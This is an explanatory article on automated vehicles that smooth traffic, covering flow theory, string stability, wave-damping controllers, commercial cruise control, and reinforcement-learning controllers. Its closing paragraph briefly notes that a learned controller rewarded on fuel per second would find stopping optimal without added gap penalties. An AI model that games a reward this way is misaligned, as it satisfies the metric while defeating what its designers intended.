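# Automated vehicles as traffic regulators: gains for the traffic and costs to the vehicle

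## What does it mean to use automated vehicles to regulate traffic?

Traffic regulation by automated vehicles means driving or routing a small number of software-controlled cars so that traffic as a whole moves better, including the human drivers who make up most of it. A regulating vehicle might hold a steadier, slightly lower speed in dense traffic so that the drivers behind it brake less, or take a longer road so that a crowded one clears. Either method can help under the right conditions, but most of the benefit goes to other drivers, while the people in the regulating car lose time.

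### Flow, density and speed

Traffic engineers describe a stretch of road by three quantities. Density, k, is the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane. Speed, v, is how fast they travel on average. Flow, q, is the number that pass a fixed point in an hour, and it equals density times speed: q = k × v. Flow is therefore low in both of the situations that the University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship* uses as examples: a jam, where there are many cars but they hardly move, and a nearly empty road, where the few cars go as fast as they like. Flow reaches its maximum, the road's capacity, at a density in between, which engineers call the critical density.

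The curve that relates the three is the fundamental diagram. One version in a textbook chapter, TU Delft's *Fundamental diagrams*, takes its values from a Dutch motorway: a free speed of 110 km/h, a critical density of 27 vehicles per kilometre of lane, and a jam density of 110, at which everything stands still. Its formulas give these figures for a single lane:

| Vehicles per km | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles per hour) |
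|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 27 (critical density) | 83 | 2,241 |
| 60 | 22.5 | 1,350 |
| 110 (jam density) | 0 | 0 |

At 60 vehicles per kilometre, the lane holds more than twice as many cars as at 27, but its flow is 40 per cent lower. A queue reduces flow further than density alone would, because drivers leave longer gaps coming out of a jam than they did going in. A model in the same chapter uses typical gaps of 1.2 seconds between cars before traffic breaks down and 1.6 seconds after. It puts the capacity of a lane at 2,400 vehicles an hour in free flow and 1,895 once a queue has formed, a drop of 21 per cent, though drops on real roads are usually smaller. Because of this loss of capacity, it is better to prevent a breakdown than to clear the queue afterwards.

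Dense traffic can break down without an accident or roadworks. In an interview for idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (2026), a German science-news release, the mathematician Benjamin Seibold of Temple University explains that when one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows from car to car until it becomes a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. (A line of cars in which the disturbance shrinks instead is "string stable".) Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) describe this mathematically in *Flow*. Traffic on a single lane has a fast, desirable equilibrium in which every car keeps the same speed and the same gap, but it is unstable given how people drive. Traffic tends instead towards stop-and-go waves, in which the average speed is lower. In the classic demonstration, 22 people drove on a 230-metre circular track with no lane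 changes, merges or lights, and waves still appeared, bringing some cars to a complete stop.

### What counts as an automated vehicle

Automated vehicles range from cars with adaptive cruise control to driverless taxis. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard scale, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead, is Level 1. Level 2 systems also steer, while the driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 0 in town and Level 2 on the motorway.

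Many experiments build on adaptive cruise control. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models it as having two modes. It holds the speed the driver has set when no car is close ahead, and switches to keeping a set gap and matching speed when there is a slower car in front. A vehicle that regulates traffic only by adjusting its speed needs little more hardware than this. Changing lanes to improve traffic takes more automation. Following an assigned route requires, in principle, no automated pedals or steering, only a driver or system that obeys the navigation software.

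Traffic that includes both automated and human-driven vehicles is called mixed traffic, or "mixed autonomy" in much of the research literature, and the automated share is called the penetration rate. Wu and colleagues point out that the least understood part of the transition is the long period between almost no automated cars and only automated cars. A designer knows how every vehicle will behave in a fully automated system, but not in mixed traffic, where people drive most of the vehicles.

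### From signals on the ramp to cars in the stream

Engineers were regulating motorway traffic for the common good long before automated driving. They first put signals on the on-ramps of Chicago's Eisenhower Expressway in 1963, according to North Carolina's transportation department. These ramp meters let cars onto the motorway one or two at a time. *Ramp Metering*, a primer from the US Federal Highway Administration, explains that cars arriving in a tight pack force drivers on the main road to slow down or stop, and the slowdown grows into congestion. The meter breaks up the pack and keeps total traffic close to what the road can carry. One widely known method, ALINEA, measures how full the motorway is just past the ramp and holds more cars back when that figure exceeds a target.

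Ramp meters make some drivers wait so that traffic as a whole can move faster. On 1 June 2026, Riverside County in California switched on a coordinated set along eight miles of Interstate 15, together with electronic signs that recommend a speed. Its transportation commission told drivers in RCTC's *Commission’s project incorporates smart tech to improve traffic flow along I-15* (2026) that they might wait slightly longer at the ramp so that overall travel times could improve. FHWA reports that total travel times generally fall even with the ramp queue included. That is an average, and a driver who waits at the meter and leaves at the next exit may well have a longer trip. The meter stops every driver, whether or not they consent.

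An automated car can regulate traffic from inside the stream, though its owner could switch the function off. This approach is attractive because the car needs no new equipment on the road and travels with the cars it influences. Lee and colleagues call such cars "Lagrangian" actuators, after the fluid mechanics term for a viewpoint that moves with the flow.

The idea of using automated vehicles to regulate traffic goes back at least to the 1990s, when a US consortium that included General Motors and the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated closely spaced platoons of automated cars on Interstate 15 near San Diego. The programme ended in the late 1990s as research budgets tightened, and its dependence on special infrastructure had already been a problem. Commercial development in the 2010s then concentrated on the individual car. In 2016 a group of researchers in Arizona repeated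 an earlier ring-track experiment, this time with one partly automated car among the 22, and showed that suitable software in that car could reduce stop-and-go waves. Wu and colleagues followed with Flow, a software package for training such controllers in simulation. The largest test came in November 2022, when a research consortium named CIRCLES sent 100 cars onto Interstate 24 near Nashville. A central server calculated target speeds from live traffic data and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. Software in each car overrode the factory cruise control, taking account of the traffic immediately ahead.

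### Individual utility and system objective

Two symbols make the conflict precise. Let U_i be the individual utility of vehicle i: what its occupant or owner gains or loses on the trip in time, fuel, comfort, safety and money. If only time mattered, U_i would be −T_i, where T_i is that vehicle's travel time. Let J be the system objective, a quantity summed over all the vehicles on the road. The commonest choice is total travel time,

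J = T_1 + T_2 + … + T_N,

which a regulator tries to make small. Fuel and speed variation are alternatives, and some researchers turn the sign round and maximise an average speed.

An externality is an effect, good or bad, that one vehicle's choice has on others. Every car on a busy road produces externalities, and a regulating vehicle produces a good one on purpose. Automated cars can also produce bad ones. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2025) lists simulations and field experiments in which poorly designed automated driving lowered a road's capacity, made traffic less stable or left human drivers worse off.

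In a hypothetical example, a regulating car loses 30 seconds by holding back, and 40 drivers behind it save five seconds each. The externality is a benefit of 200 seconds, and total travel time J falls by 170 seconds. The manoeuvre therefore benefits the system, although it delays the person in the regulating car.

A Pareto improvement is a stricter standard, requiring that no U_i decrease and at least one increase. The example fails this standard because one vehicle is worse off, which can't be seen from J because J is only a total. The 200 seconds gained would make up for the 30 lost several times over if drivers could transfer time to one another, but they can't.

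Changes that meet the standard are at least conceivable. Chen and colleagues sketch one for automated cars that can follow each other more closely than they follow human drivers. When these cars are scattered at random among human drivers, everyone moves at the same speed. Grouping them together frees road space, which lets both the automated cars and the human drivers go faster.

### Reinforcement learning

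Many of the controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. At each moment the program receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action, and the rule by which it picks is its policy. The action changes the situation and yields a reward r. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to raise the expected value of the discounted sum

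r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …,

where γ is a number no greater than one that makes later rewards count for less.

Wu and colleagues used the method on a simulated ring road with 22 cars. Of these, 21 followed a standard formula for human driving, and the other learned how to drive. The learning car's inputs were its own speed, its distance from the car in front and the difference in speed between the two. For the first 75 seconds of each run, it also followed the human formula so that waves had time to form, then switched to the learned policy. The reward combined a penalty for accelerating with the average speed of all 22 cars, in which the learning car's own speed counted the same as any other's.

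The designer expresses the whole goal in that formula. Replacing the average speed with the car's own speed trains a self-interested driver by the same method, as Chen and colleagues do in their experiment. The method is convenient because nobody has to solve the equations of traffic first. However, training finds a policy that is better than similar policies but not necessarily the best one, and its performance has been shown only in the simulator.

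### The problem as researchers state it

Chen and colleagues use the word "regulators" for automated vehicles whose behaviour serves measures such as travel time, fuel consumption or the stability of the flow. They write that the improvements often come "at the expense of AVs' own utilities", because the designs contain no explicit mechanism to protect the vehicle. In the notation above, the designer optimises J without constraining U_i for the regulating car. They also discuss attempts to fix this, such as Liu and co-workers' method, which plans an automated car's motion to reduce the fuel and time it uses while improving the fuel efficiency of nearby cars. Chen and colleagues write that these methods seem heuristic, with no theory of why they work and no guarantee for the vehicle or the system.

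This judgement comes from the introduction to a paper that goes on to propose an alternative, and it includes no figures for how much the regulating vehicles lose. The claim that there is no guarantee is easier to accept than the word "often", which depends on measurements from particular experiments. Losses also differ a good deal between the two main ways of regulating traffic.

One way to regulate traffic is through driving behaviour, meaning the choice of speed, gap and lane. The regulating car stays on the road it would have used anyway and influences the vehicles behind it. *Learn2Drive* (2025) calls such a car a "traffic regulator" and makes its acceleration depend on a parameter, φ, that sets the weight of individual against collective benefit. On any one trip, the car is likely to lose only some seconds, or a place in the queue when another driver moves into the gap. Very few cars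 may be enough, since drivers in a single lane cannot pass the one in front. According to idw, Seibold's earlier analyses show that a single car is enough under certain conditions.

The other is route choice, where the regulating car leaves the quickest road to someone else and can lose minutes by doing so. The possible gain is the difference in total travel time between a user equilibrium, where no driver can save time by switching roads alone, and the system optimum, where total travel time is lowest. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, model human drivers who minimise their own time alongside automated vehicles that minimise everyone's. They derive conditions under which adding the altruistic vehicles lowers total travel time, leaves it unchanged or raises it. The number of automated vehicles also matters more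 here. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), on congestion at bottlenecks, notes that when automated vehicles are few, self-interested human drivers may limit or even cancel their effect.

### What is on the road today

Ramp meters are in everyday use in several US states and much of Europe. Adaptive cruise control and Level 2 systems are widely available in ordinary cars, but Lee and colleagues observe that manufacturers design them mainly for safety and comfort, and hardly for traffic efficiency. Driverless cars carry paying passengers. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with Waymo's service in September, and by mid-October anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail one of its cars, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000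 Cars By The End Of 2027*, or fewer than 300 per city on average. Driverless lorries run on a few highways, and Roberts (2026), in *Driverless 18‑wheelers are on a few highways*, expects widespread use to be a long way off.

Using the cars themselves to regulate traffic is still at the research stage. Yi and Wei's results on routing are theorems and numerical experiments. Seibold, working with the Fraunhofer institute ITWM in Germany, was still using a driving simulator in September 2026 to study how human drivers, automation and traffic flow affect one another. Even in the Nashville test, most of the 100 cars were stock models that later went back to their manufacturers, so the engineers had to keep every modification easy to undo.

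## How can one automated vehicle calm the cars around it?

An automated car can calm traffic because every driver behind it responds to its speed, either directly or through the drivers in between. If it changes speed less than the car in front does, the wave of speed changes is weaker for everyone behind it. Whether one car is enough depends on how people drive, and much of what researchers know about that comes from studying cars on circular tracks.

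### A jam without a bottleneck

Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published the classic circular-track demonstration in 2008. Their drivers tried to hold a steady 30 km/h, according to *An accident?* (2008), a press release from the Institute of Physics. Traffic flowed evenly at first, but tiny differences in speed grew into a cluster of cars that stopped briefly. The cluster moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, the speed of jams on real motorways. The researchers concluded that a bottleneck may trigger a jam but is not its essential cause, because even flow is unstable above a certain density.

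### Why small disturbances grow

A car-following law is an equation that predicts a driver's acceleration from the distance to the car ahead and the speeds of the two cars. One widely used version, the optimal velocity model with a relative-speed term, describes car i behind car i−1 as follows:

acceleration of car i = α × (V(s) − v_i) + β × (v_{i−1} − v_i)

Here s is the spacing between the two cars, v_i is the speed of car i, and V(s) is the speed its driver would choose at that spacing. The number α measures how strongly the driver adjusts their speed towards V(s), and β measures how strongly they match the speed of the car ahead. In *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018), V(s) rises along a smooth curve from zero at 5 metres to 30 metres per second (m/s) at 35 metres, passing through 15 m/s at 20 metres.

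If every car has the same spacing s* and drives at V(s*), nobody accelerates. To find out whether this even flow survives a small disturbance, one linearises the law, which means replacing the curve V(s) by a straight line that touches it at s*. The slope of that line, V'(s*), is the change in a driver's chosen speed for each metre of spacing gained or lost. Writing p_i and u_i for car i's small deviations in spacing and speed gives:

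rate of change of p_i = u_{i−1} − u_i

rate of change of u_i = αV' × p_i − (α + β) × u_i + β × u_{i−1}

Now let the car in front speed up and slow down slightly in a regular rhythm, at ω radians per second, so that one cycle lasts 2π/ω seconds. The follower falls into the same rhythm. The ratio G between the follower's swing in speed and the leader's satisfies

G² = ((αV')² + β²ω²) / ((αV' − ω²)² + (α + β)²ω²).

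The swing shrinks from one car to the next if G is below 1. Multiplying out, G is at most 1 when ω² + α² + 2αβ − 2αV' is zero or more. Very slow rhythms, with ω close to zero, are the hardest to satisfy. A line of such drivers therefore damps every rhythm only if

α + 2β ≥ 2V'(s*).

This is the condition for string stability. It requires drivers' responses to be strong enough relative to how steeply their chosen speed depends on spacing. When the responses are too weak, a driver slows late, loses more space than intended, and has to drop below the leader's speed to regain it. The next driver then faces a larger drop in speed.

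Zheng and colleagues give their simulated drivers α = 0.6 and β = 0.9, and at 20 metres V' is 1.57. The left side of the condition is 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4 and the right side is 3.14, so the condition fails and disturbances grow, though slowly. According to the formula for G, the oscillation that grows most has a period of about 14 seconds, and each driver enlarges it by roughly 2.4 per cent. After 20 drivers it is about 60 per cent larger, and on a ring it then travels round again. Oscillations with periods shorter than about nine seconds still shrink.

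Density matters because V' changes with spacing. For the same drivers, the condition fails only at spacings between about 13 and 27 metres, or roughly 37 to 75 cars per kilometre. At wider spacings, losing a metre hardly affects the chosen speed. In nearly stationary traffic, the chosen speed is close to zero and again changes little. Waves therefore arise in this model when traffic is dense but still moving.

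### Absorbing a wave

Changing how millions of people drive is hard, but one automated car in the line can drive differently. Suppose the car ahead of it is caught in a traffic wave and alternates between ten seconds at 9 m/s and ten seconds at 5 m/s. The automated car holds the average speed, 7 m/s.

1. While the car ahead drives at 9 m/s, the gap opens by two metres every second and ends up 20 metres longer.
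2. The car ahead slows to 5 m/s. The automated car keeps to 7 m/s and uses up the 20 metres without braking.
3. The driver behind the automated car has followed a car at a constant 7 m/s throughout, and so has no reason to brake. Nor do the drivers further back.

Both cars cover 140 metres in each 20-second cycle. The automated car absorbs the variation in speed by letting its gap vary, so it needs extra space, and more of it for a stronger or longer wave. If the spare gap runs out partway through the slow phase, the car has to brake and passes on part of the wave.

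The automated car's speed is just as important. At 8 m/s, it would gain 20 metres on the car ahead in every cycle until it had to brake and started a new wave. At 6 m/s, it would fall 20 metres further back in every cycle and hold up everyone behind it.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier test of this idea on a closed course with five cars. The lead car slowed as if driving through a jam and then sped up again. The third car had left a large gap beforehand, so it could keep its cruising speed and absorb the slowdown.

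### Two controllers: FollowerStopper and the PI controller

Stern and colleagues built two controllers on this principle and tested them in Arizona on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars. A person steered the automated car while software set its speed, using the car's own speed and the gap ahead, measured 30 times a second.

FollowerStopper drives at a target speed U whenever that is safe. An observer outside the car supplies U. The software works out three threshold gaps, in metres, from the speed c at which the car is closing on the one ahead:

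g1 = 4.5 + c²/(2 × 1.5)

g2 = 5.25 + c²/(2 × 1.0)

g3 = 6.0 + c²/(2 × 0.5)

If the gap is steady or growing, c is zero. The last term in each line is the distance the car needs to lose its closing speed at a constant deceleration of 1.5, 1.0 or 0.5 m/s². The measured gap then determines the command. In the table, w is the lower of U and the speed of the car ahead.

| Measured gap | Commanded speed |
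|---|---|
| Up to g1 | Zero |
| Between g1 and g2 | Rises steadily from zero to w |
| Between g2 and g3 | Rises steadily from w to U |
| Above g3 | U |

For example, a car closing on the one ahead at 3 m/s has thresholds of 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres. With U at 7.5 m/s, the car ahead at 4.5 m/s and a gap of 12 metres, the command is about 5.8 m/s. At 15 metres the car would still drive at its full target speed.

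The second controller, a proportional-integral (PI) controller with saturation, finds its own target. PI control is a standard industrial method that corrects both for the present error and for the error accumulated so far. Here the error is the difference from the average speed of traffic, which the car estimates by averaging its own speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. "Saturation" means that the rule changes at very short and very long gaps. At a gap of 7 metres or less, the target is the average speed U. From there it rises with the gap, reaching U + 1 m/s at 30 metres, so that the car slowly catches up. The software updates its command in this way:

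new command = b × (a × target + (1 − a) × speed of car ahead) + (1 − b) × old command

The weight a is 0 when the gap is at or below a safety distance of at least 4 metres, and rises to 1 over the next 2 metres. The weight b equals 1 − a/2. When the gap is at or below the safety distance, the command is the speed of the car ahead, with no smoothing. When the gap exceeds the safety distance by 2 metres or more, the command is the average of the old command and the target, and the speed of the car ahead has no weight.

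Both controllers damped the waves, and so did a trained human driver who held a speed supplied by an observer. When the observer raised FollowerStopper's target speed to 8 m/s, faster than the traffic could go on average, a wave came back. The experiment made waves likely because the instructions emphasized catching up whenever a gap opened. Stern and colleagues chose these instructions so that the human drivers would not smooth the traffic themselves and obscure the automated car's effect.

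### What control theory can prove

Designers tuned the parameters of FollowerStopper and the PI controller in simulations and car-following tests. *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) classes both as heuristic methods. They may need retuning when traffic conditions change, their performance has no theoretical guarantee, and they tend to leave long gaps that other drivers can move into. A theorem about the traffic itself is more general because it can establish whether any suitable controller exists.

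Zheng and colleagues proved such a theorem for a ring of length L with n cars, one of them automated. Two deviations for each car, in spacing and in speed, describe the state of the traffic, which makes 2n numbers in all. The only input is the automated car's acceleration. The theorem uses two standard notions:

- Traffic is *controllable* if some choice of input can take it from any starting state to any other state in any given time.
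- Traffic is *stabilisable* if every part of the motion that the input cannot change is already stable.

They found that the ring is not completely controllable but is always stabilisable, for any number of cars and even if the human drivers on their own would produce waves.

The proof first splits the automated car's acceleration into what a human driver would do in its place and a correction added to that. The split does not change what the input can achieve, but it makes all n cars follow the same equation. The ring is then symmetrical, so any disturbance can be broken down into patterns with one crest around the ring, two crests, and so on. Each pattern evolves independently, and the correction acts on all of them, except that it cannot change the sum of all the spacings.

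The physical reason is simple. The spacings must add up to L, because no car can make the road longer. This quantity is "stable" in the limited sense that it stays constant, so it does no harm if the designer allows for it. With human drivers at spacing s*, the automated car's own target spacing must be exactly what remains, L − (n − 1) × s*. If the designer chooses any other value, traffic settles at a different speed from the intended one. (In one special case, when V' equals β, the automated car also loses its influence over n − 1 other parts of the motion, but these die away without help.)

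Zheng and colleagues then computed a controller that sets the automated car's acceleration from the deviations of every car on the ring, with weights that minimise the effect of disturbances wherever they start. The measure of that effect combines the spacing and speed errors of all cars with the automated car's control effort. The automated car's errors count the same as every other car's, so this is a system objective of the kind J represents, with no separate protection for the car's own trip. In simulation, an automated car that reacted only to the car directly ahead stopped the disturbance from growing, but small waves persisted for a long time. The new controller removed them quickly, though it could not avoid hard braking if the disturbance began among the ten cars directly ahead.

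Wang and colleagues extended the theorem to drivers who differ from one another. The ring is still stabilisable under a mild condition on the drivers' parameters, and parameters drawn at random satisfy that condition with probability one. Wang and colleagues also designed a controller that needs data only from cars within communication range, although the method no longer guarantees the best possible controller.

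A ring of traffic counts as stabilisable however long it takes to calm. In theory, one automated car can settle a ring with a thousand human drivers. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, one automated car could settle about 20 human drivers within 30 seconds, and using two roughly halved both the time and each car's control effort.

### The limit on speed

The same analysis gives the maximum speed to which the automated car can bring the traffic. Human drivers go faster only if they have more space, and on a ring that space has to come from the automated car's own spacing. That spacing can't fall below zero, so the human drivers' spacing must stay below L/(n − 1). The maximum speed is the one they would choose at that limit. With k automated cars, the limit becomes L/(n − k), which allows a higher speed.

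On Zheng and colleagues' 400-metre ring, 20 evenly spaced cars have 20 metres each and travel at 15 m/s. If the automated car gave up all its space, the other 19 would have about 21 metres each and travel at just under 16.7 m/s. In the simulation, with one car automated, all 20 cars reached 16 m/s, a gain of over 6 per cent.

Their formulas imply that at 16 m/s the automated car has a spacing of only about 8 metres, or half a second of driving. The model ignores the length of the cars, so the real gap would be even shorter. The speed gain thus comes from following very closely, whereas absorbing a wave takes a long gap. The car can first damp a wave and then close up, but once it is half a second behind the next car, it has almost no space left to absorb a new wave. The 6 per cent is better read as a mathematical possibility than as a safe operating point.

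### What the theorems assume

Zheng and colleagues list several simplifications. Their automated car receives the positions and speeds of all the other cars. The human drivers are identical, react without delay, and drive in a single lane. The designer also knows the drivers' car-following law in advance. Wang and colleagues relax the assumptions of identical drivers and complete information, but keep the single-lane ring.

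Linearisation is a further assumption, and it describes only small disturbances around even flow. Zheng and colleagues' controller still worked when they tested it on the full nonlinear model, including a sudden drop from 15 to 5 m/s. However, a linear test can only show whether a small disturbance starts to grow, not how large the wave eventually becomes. Shen, Dai and Huang (2025), in *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC*, argue that linear stability does not always fully describe how traffic behaves. In their simulations of coordinated cars on a ring, traffic could also settle into shallow waves, somewhere between even flow and stop-and-go. Passengers might barely notice such waves, but the traffic would fail the linear test.

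### From the ring to the open road

Drivers respond to the car in front, so an automated car influences only the traffic behind it. On a ring with 20 or so other cars, that traffic extends round to the car in front, so the calm the automated car creates comes back to it from ahead. On an open road, the calm doesn't return, and new disturbances keep arriving from ahead.

Ordinary adaptive cruise control responds only to the car ahead. In leading cruise control, the automated car adapts to the traffic ahead and also uses information about the cars behind it, so that it can lead them towards a steady speed. *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* (2020) proves that the automated car can control the state of the vehicles behind it. It also examines head-to-tail string stability, which requires a disturbance to be smaller at the tail of a group of cars than at its head, even if it grows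 in between.

If we ignore any feedback from behind, the disturbance at the tail is the disturbance at the head multiplied by each car's ratio G in turn. If an automated car halves a wave and each human driver behind it enlarges the wave by the 2.4 per cent from the worked example, the wave is back to its original size after about 29 drivers. One automated car therefore calms a limited stretch of traffic, and a long queue needs several spaced along it.

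To choose an acceleration, the controller still needs to predict how the drivers behind will react. Their car-following laws are hard to measure, and even their preferred spacing is unknown on a real road. Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid using these laws in *Implementation and Experimental Validation of Data-Driven Predictive Control*. Their controller uses recorded speeds for all the vehicles and recorded spacings for the automated ones. Willems' fundamental lemma shows that any short stretch of a linear system's behaviour is a combination of recorded stretches, provided the recordings are varied enough. The controller therefore combines past recordings to predict the next few seconds, then picks the best action that avoids a collision. It damped waves on both a straight road and a ring, but the vehicles were miniature robots, and the "human" ones followed a programmed car-following model.

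Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, faced the problem on a real motorway, with one of the 100 cars in the Nashville test. They list difficulties that the ring conceals. Nobody knows the right target speed in advance, lane changes make the traffic much harder to describe, models of drivers are imprecise, and sensors sometimes lose the car ahead. Their controller calculates three accelerations and always uses the lowest:

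- The safety value keeps the car slow enough to stop in time, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can.
- The target value steers towards the speed that traffic would have without the wave. If a central server supplies traffic data from further ahead, the software takes the target from there. Otherwise it averages the speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave period and adds a little when the gap is long.
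- The anticipation value responds early to changes in the speed of the car ahead, but as gently as safety allows.

The car calmed the traffic behind it, but oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back.

### Factory cruise control can make waves worse

Adaptive cruise control already sets the speed of many ordinary cars, but it does not necessarily calm traffic. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers and found all of them string unstable, at both the shortest and the longest following distance the driver could select. In most of the tests, the car under cruise control followed a lead car that drove a set pattern of speeds. After more than 1,200 miles of driving, the researchers fitted an equation to each car's behaviour and checked it for string stability.

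They then tested the finding with real cars. Seven identical cars followed a lead car at 50 mph, with cruise control at the shortest setting. The lead car slowed to 44 mph, and each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last one dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, or about 23 per cent per car. The simulation with the fitted equations had predicted a milder result, so the equations may understate the problem.

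The stability condition derived above helps explain these results. The fitted equation has the same form as the human car-following law, with a delay of up to a second added for the sensors. These systems try to keep a fixed time gap T behind the car ahead, so V' equals 1/T, and the condition becomes α + 2β ≥ 2/T. The table applies this condition to the model in the line test, without the delay.

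| Cruise control setting | Time gap T (seconds) | α + 2β | 2/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.82 | 0.72 | 2.44 |
| Longest | 2.05 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Neither setting comes close to meeting the condition. A longer time gap lowers the requirement, but this car also reacts more weakly at the longer setting. A system that aimed for the same distance at every speed would have T = 0 and could never meet the condition. Gunter and colleagues note that researchers have long known this, and that string-stable designs with a fixed time gap exist.

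An unstable system enlarges only some disturbances, just as the simulated drivers earlier enlarged only slow rhythms. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that a 2015 electric car's cruise control was string unstable, yet in their simulations moderately long lines of such cars still damped some disturbances. Following distance also matters. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review of tests of commercial systems, includes data in which short time gaps led to instability and longer ones promoted stability. In the 2018 cars, a longer setting usually slowed a disturbance's growth without stopping it.

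These results come from cars of the 2015 and 2018 model years, and manufacturers may have changed their software since. Gunter and colleagues caution that factory systems, though unstable, might still improve on human drivers by enlarging disturbances more slowly, and they leave that test to future work. Hayat and colleagues' wave-damping controller ran on a Toyota RAV4 using the measurements that its factory cruise control already takes, so hardware is not the obstacle.

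## What gains have simulations and road tests shown?

The reported gains from vehicles that regulate traffic range from almost nothing to an average speed two and a half times higher. Much of that range comes from the baseline, since the gains are far larger when measured against stop-and-go waves than against calm traffic. They also tend to be larger in simulations, where equations represent the human drivers, than on real motorways.

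### Learned controllers on simulated roads

Wu and colleagues first used Flow on the ring of 22 simulated cars. With one car controlled, the average speed should be between that of human traffic once waves have formed and that of perfectly even human traffic, which is 4.82 m/s on a 260-metre track. It should not fall below the lower speed because a controller that did worse could hand over to a human driver.

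The learned controllers trained on tracks 220 to 270 metres long and were tested on tracks of 210 to 290 metres, so the tests included traffic both denser and thinner than any in training. They came close to the upper speed throughout. Even a neural network with two layers of three neurons each and no memory of earlier moments was enough. Training took about six hours when the car received only its three local measurements, and about 24 hours when it received data on every car on the ring.

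The two hand-designed controllers from Arizona did less well. FollowerStopper settled at 4.15 m/s on the 260-metre track, 14 per cent below the speed of even flow, because it failed to clear the waves at higher target speeds. The PI controller worked acceptably at 260 metres but fell almost to the lower limit in denser traffic. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controllers, because they were trained on the same simulated drivers they were tested with, while the PI controller kept its settings from the real track.

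Wu and colleagues then tried other layouts with nearly the same reward. In these runs the software received the position and speed of every car, information that no car on a real road has.

| Simulated road | Cars | Automated cars | Gain in average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane ring | 22 | 3 | 4% |
| One-lane ring | 22 | 11 | 27% |
| Two-lane ring | 44 | 6 | 6% |
| Figure-eight with a crossing | 14 | 1 | 57% |
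| Figure-eight with a crossing | 14 | 14 | 150% |

The paper's abstract gives a gain of 40 per cent or more with only 5 to 10 per cent of cars automated, which the ring results seem to contradict. The difference probably comes from the baseline. Traffic on the two-lane ring averaged 3.66 m/s, and the 6 per cent gain matches its margin over 3.45 m/s, the speed of perfectly even human traffic. The gain would be much larger if measured against human traffic with waves. On the one-lane ring, the automated cars exceeded the speed of even human traffic by driving in a row and following one another more closely than the simulated humans do.

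The figure-eight has no traffic light, so human drivers queue at the crossing, and a single automated car makes a large difference to the queue. But with 14 cars on 402 metres of road, the figure-eight is much simpler than a city junction.

Later work with Flow moved to roads that cars enter and leave. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of these studies. In a model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge bottleneck, using learned controllers in a small share of vehicles raised throughput considerably. Another controller, trained in a simulated roundabout, worked on a physical toy road network without further training.

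The most detailed example is a model of a Californian freeway. The researchers created waves by slowing every car to 5 m/s at the downstream end, and automated one car in ten. Each automated car's controller received only the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and was rewarded for low energy consumption. Average fuel consumption across all vehicles fell by 25 per cent, with no loss of throughput. The controller kept working when the researchers changed the downstream speed, although it never received that speed as an input. FollowerStopper performed about as well only when it was given the right target.

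That model was designed to produce waves, and automating one car in ten removed a lot of wasteful braking. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) found much smaller savings per automated car. In heavy traffic, automating half the vehicles saved 15 per cent of the energy and automating all of them saved 27 per cent, compared with the same volume of human traffic. Savings were smaller in lighter traffic because there was less braking. Fleets of hybrid cars saved at most 12 per cent and electric fleets 8.5 per cent. An electric fleet with only a few automated cars used slightly more energy than one with none, because smoother traffic let the human drivers go faster.

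### Training on recorded motorway drives

In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) used recordings of real driving to avoid the extensive calibration that a realistic simulation of a whole motorway requires. Researchers had driven an instrumented car along Interstate 24 near Nashville and recorded its speed. In the simulation, a lead car replays one of these recordings on a single lane, followed by the automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers, whose car-following law makes waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on four recordings with pronounced waves and tested on six others.

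At every step, the automated car received this reward:

r = −0.06 × F − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × P − 0.005 × (gap ÷ speed)

F is the average rate at which the 25 cars burn fuel, and a is the automated car's acceleration. P equals 1 if the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. The last term is the time gap to the car ahead, and it applies only when the gap exceeds 10 metres and the speed exceeds 1 m/s.

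The automated car's own fuel use makes up one twenty-fifth of F, the same share as any other car's. The reward doesn't include travel time for the regulating car or the cars behind it, throughput, or anything about neighbouring lanes. Because F measures fuel per second rather than per kilometre, a line of cars that hardly moves scores well. Jang and colleagues, who used the same formula, note that without the gap terms the car's best solution would be to stop.

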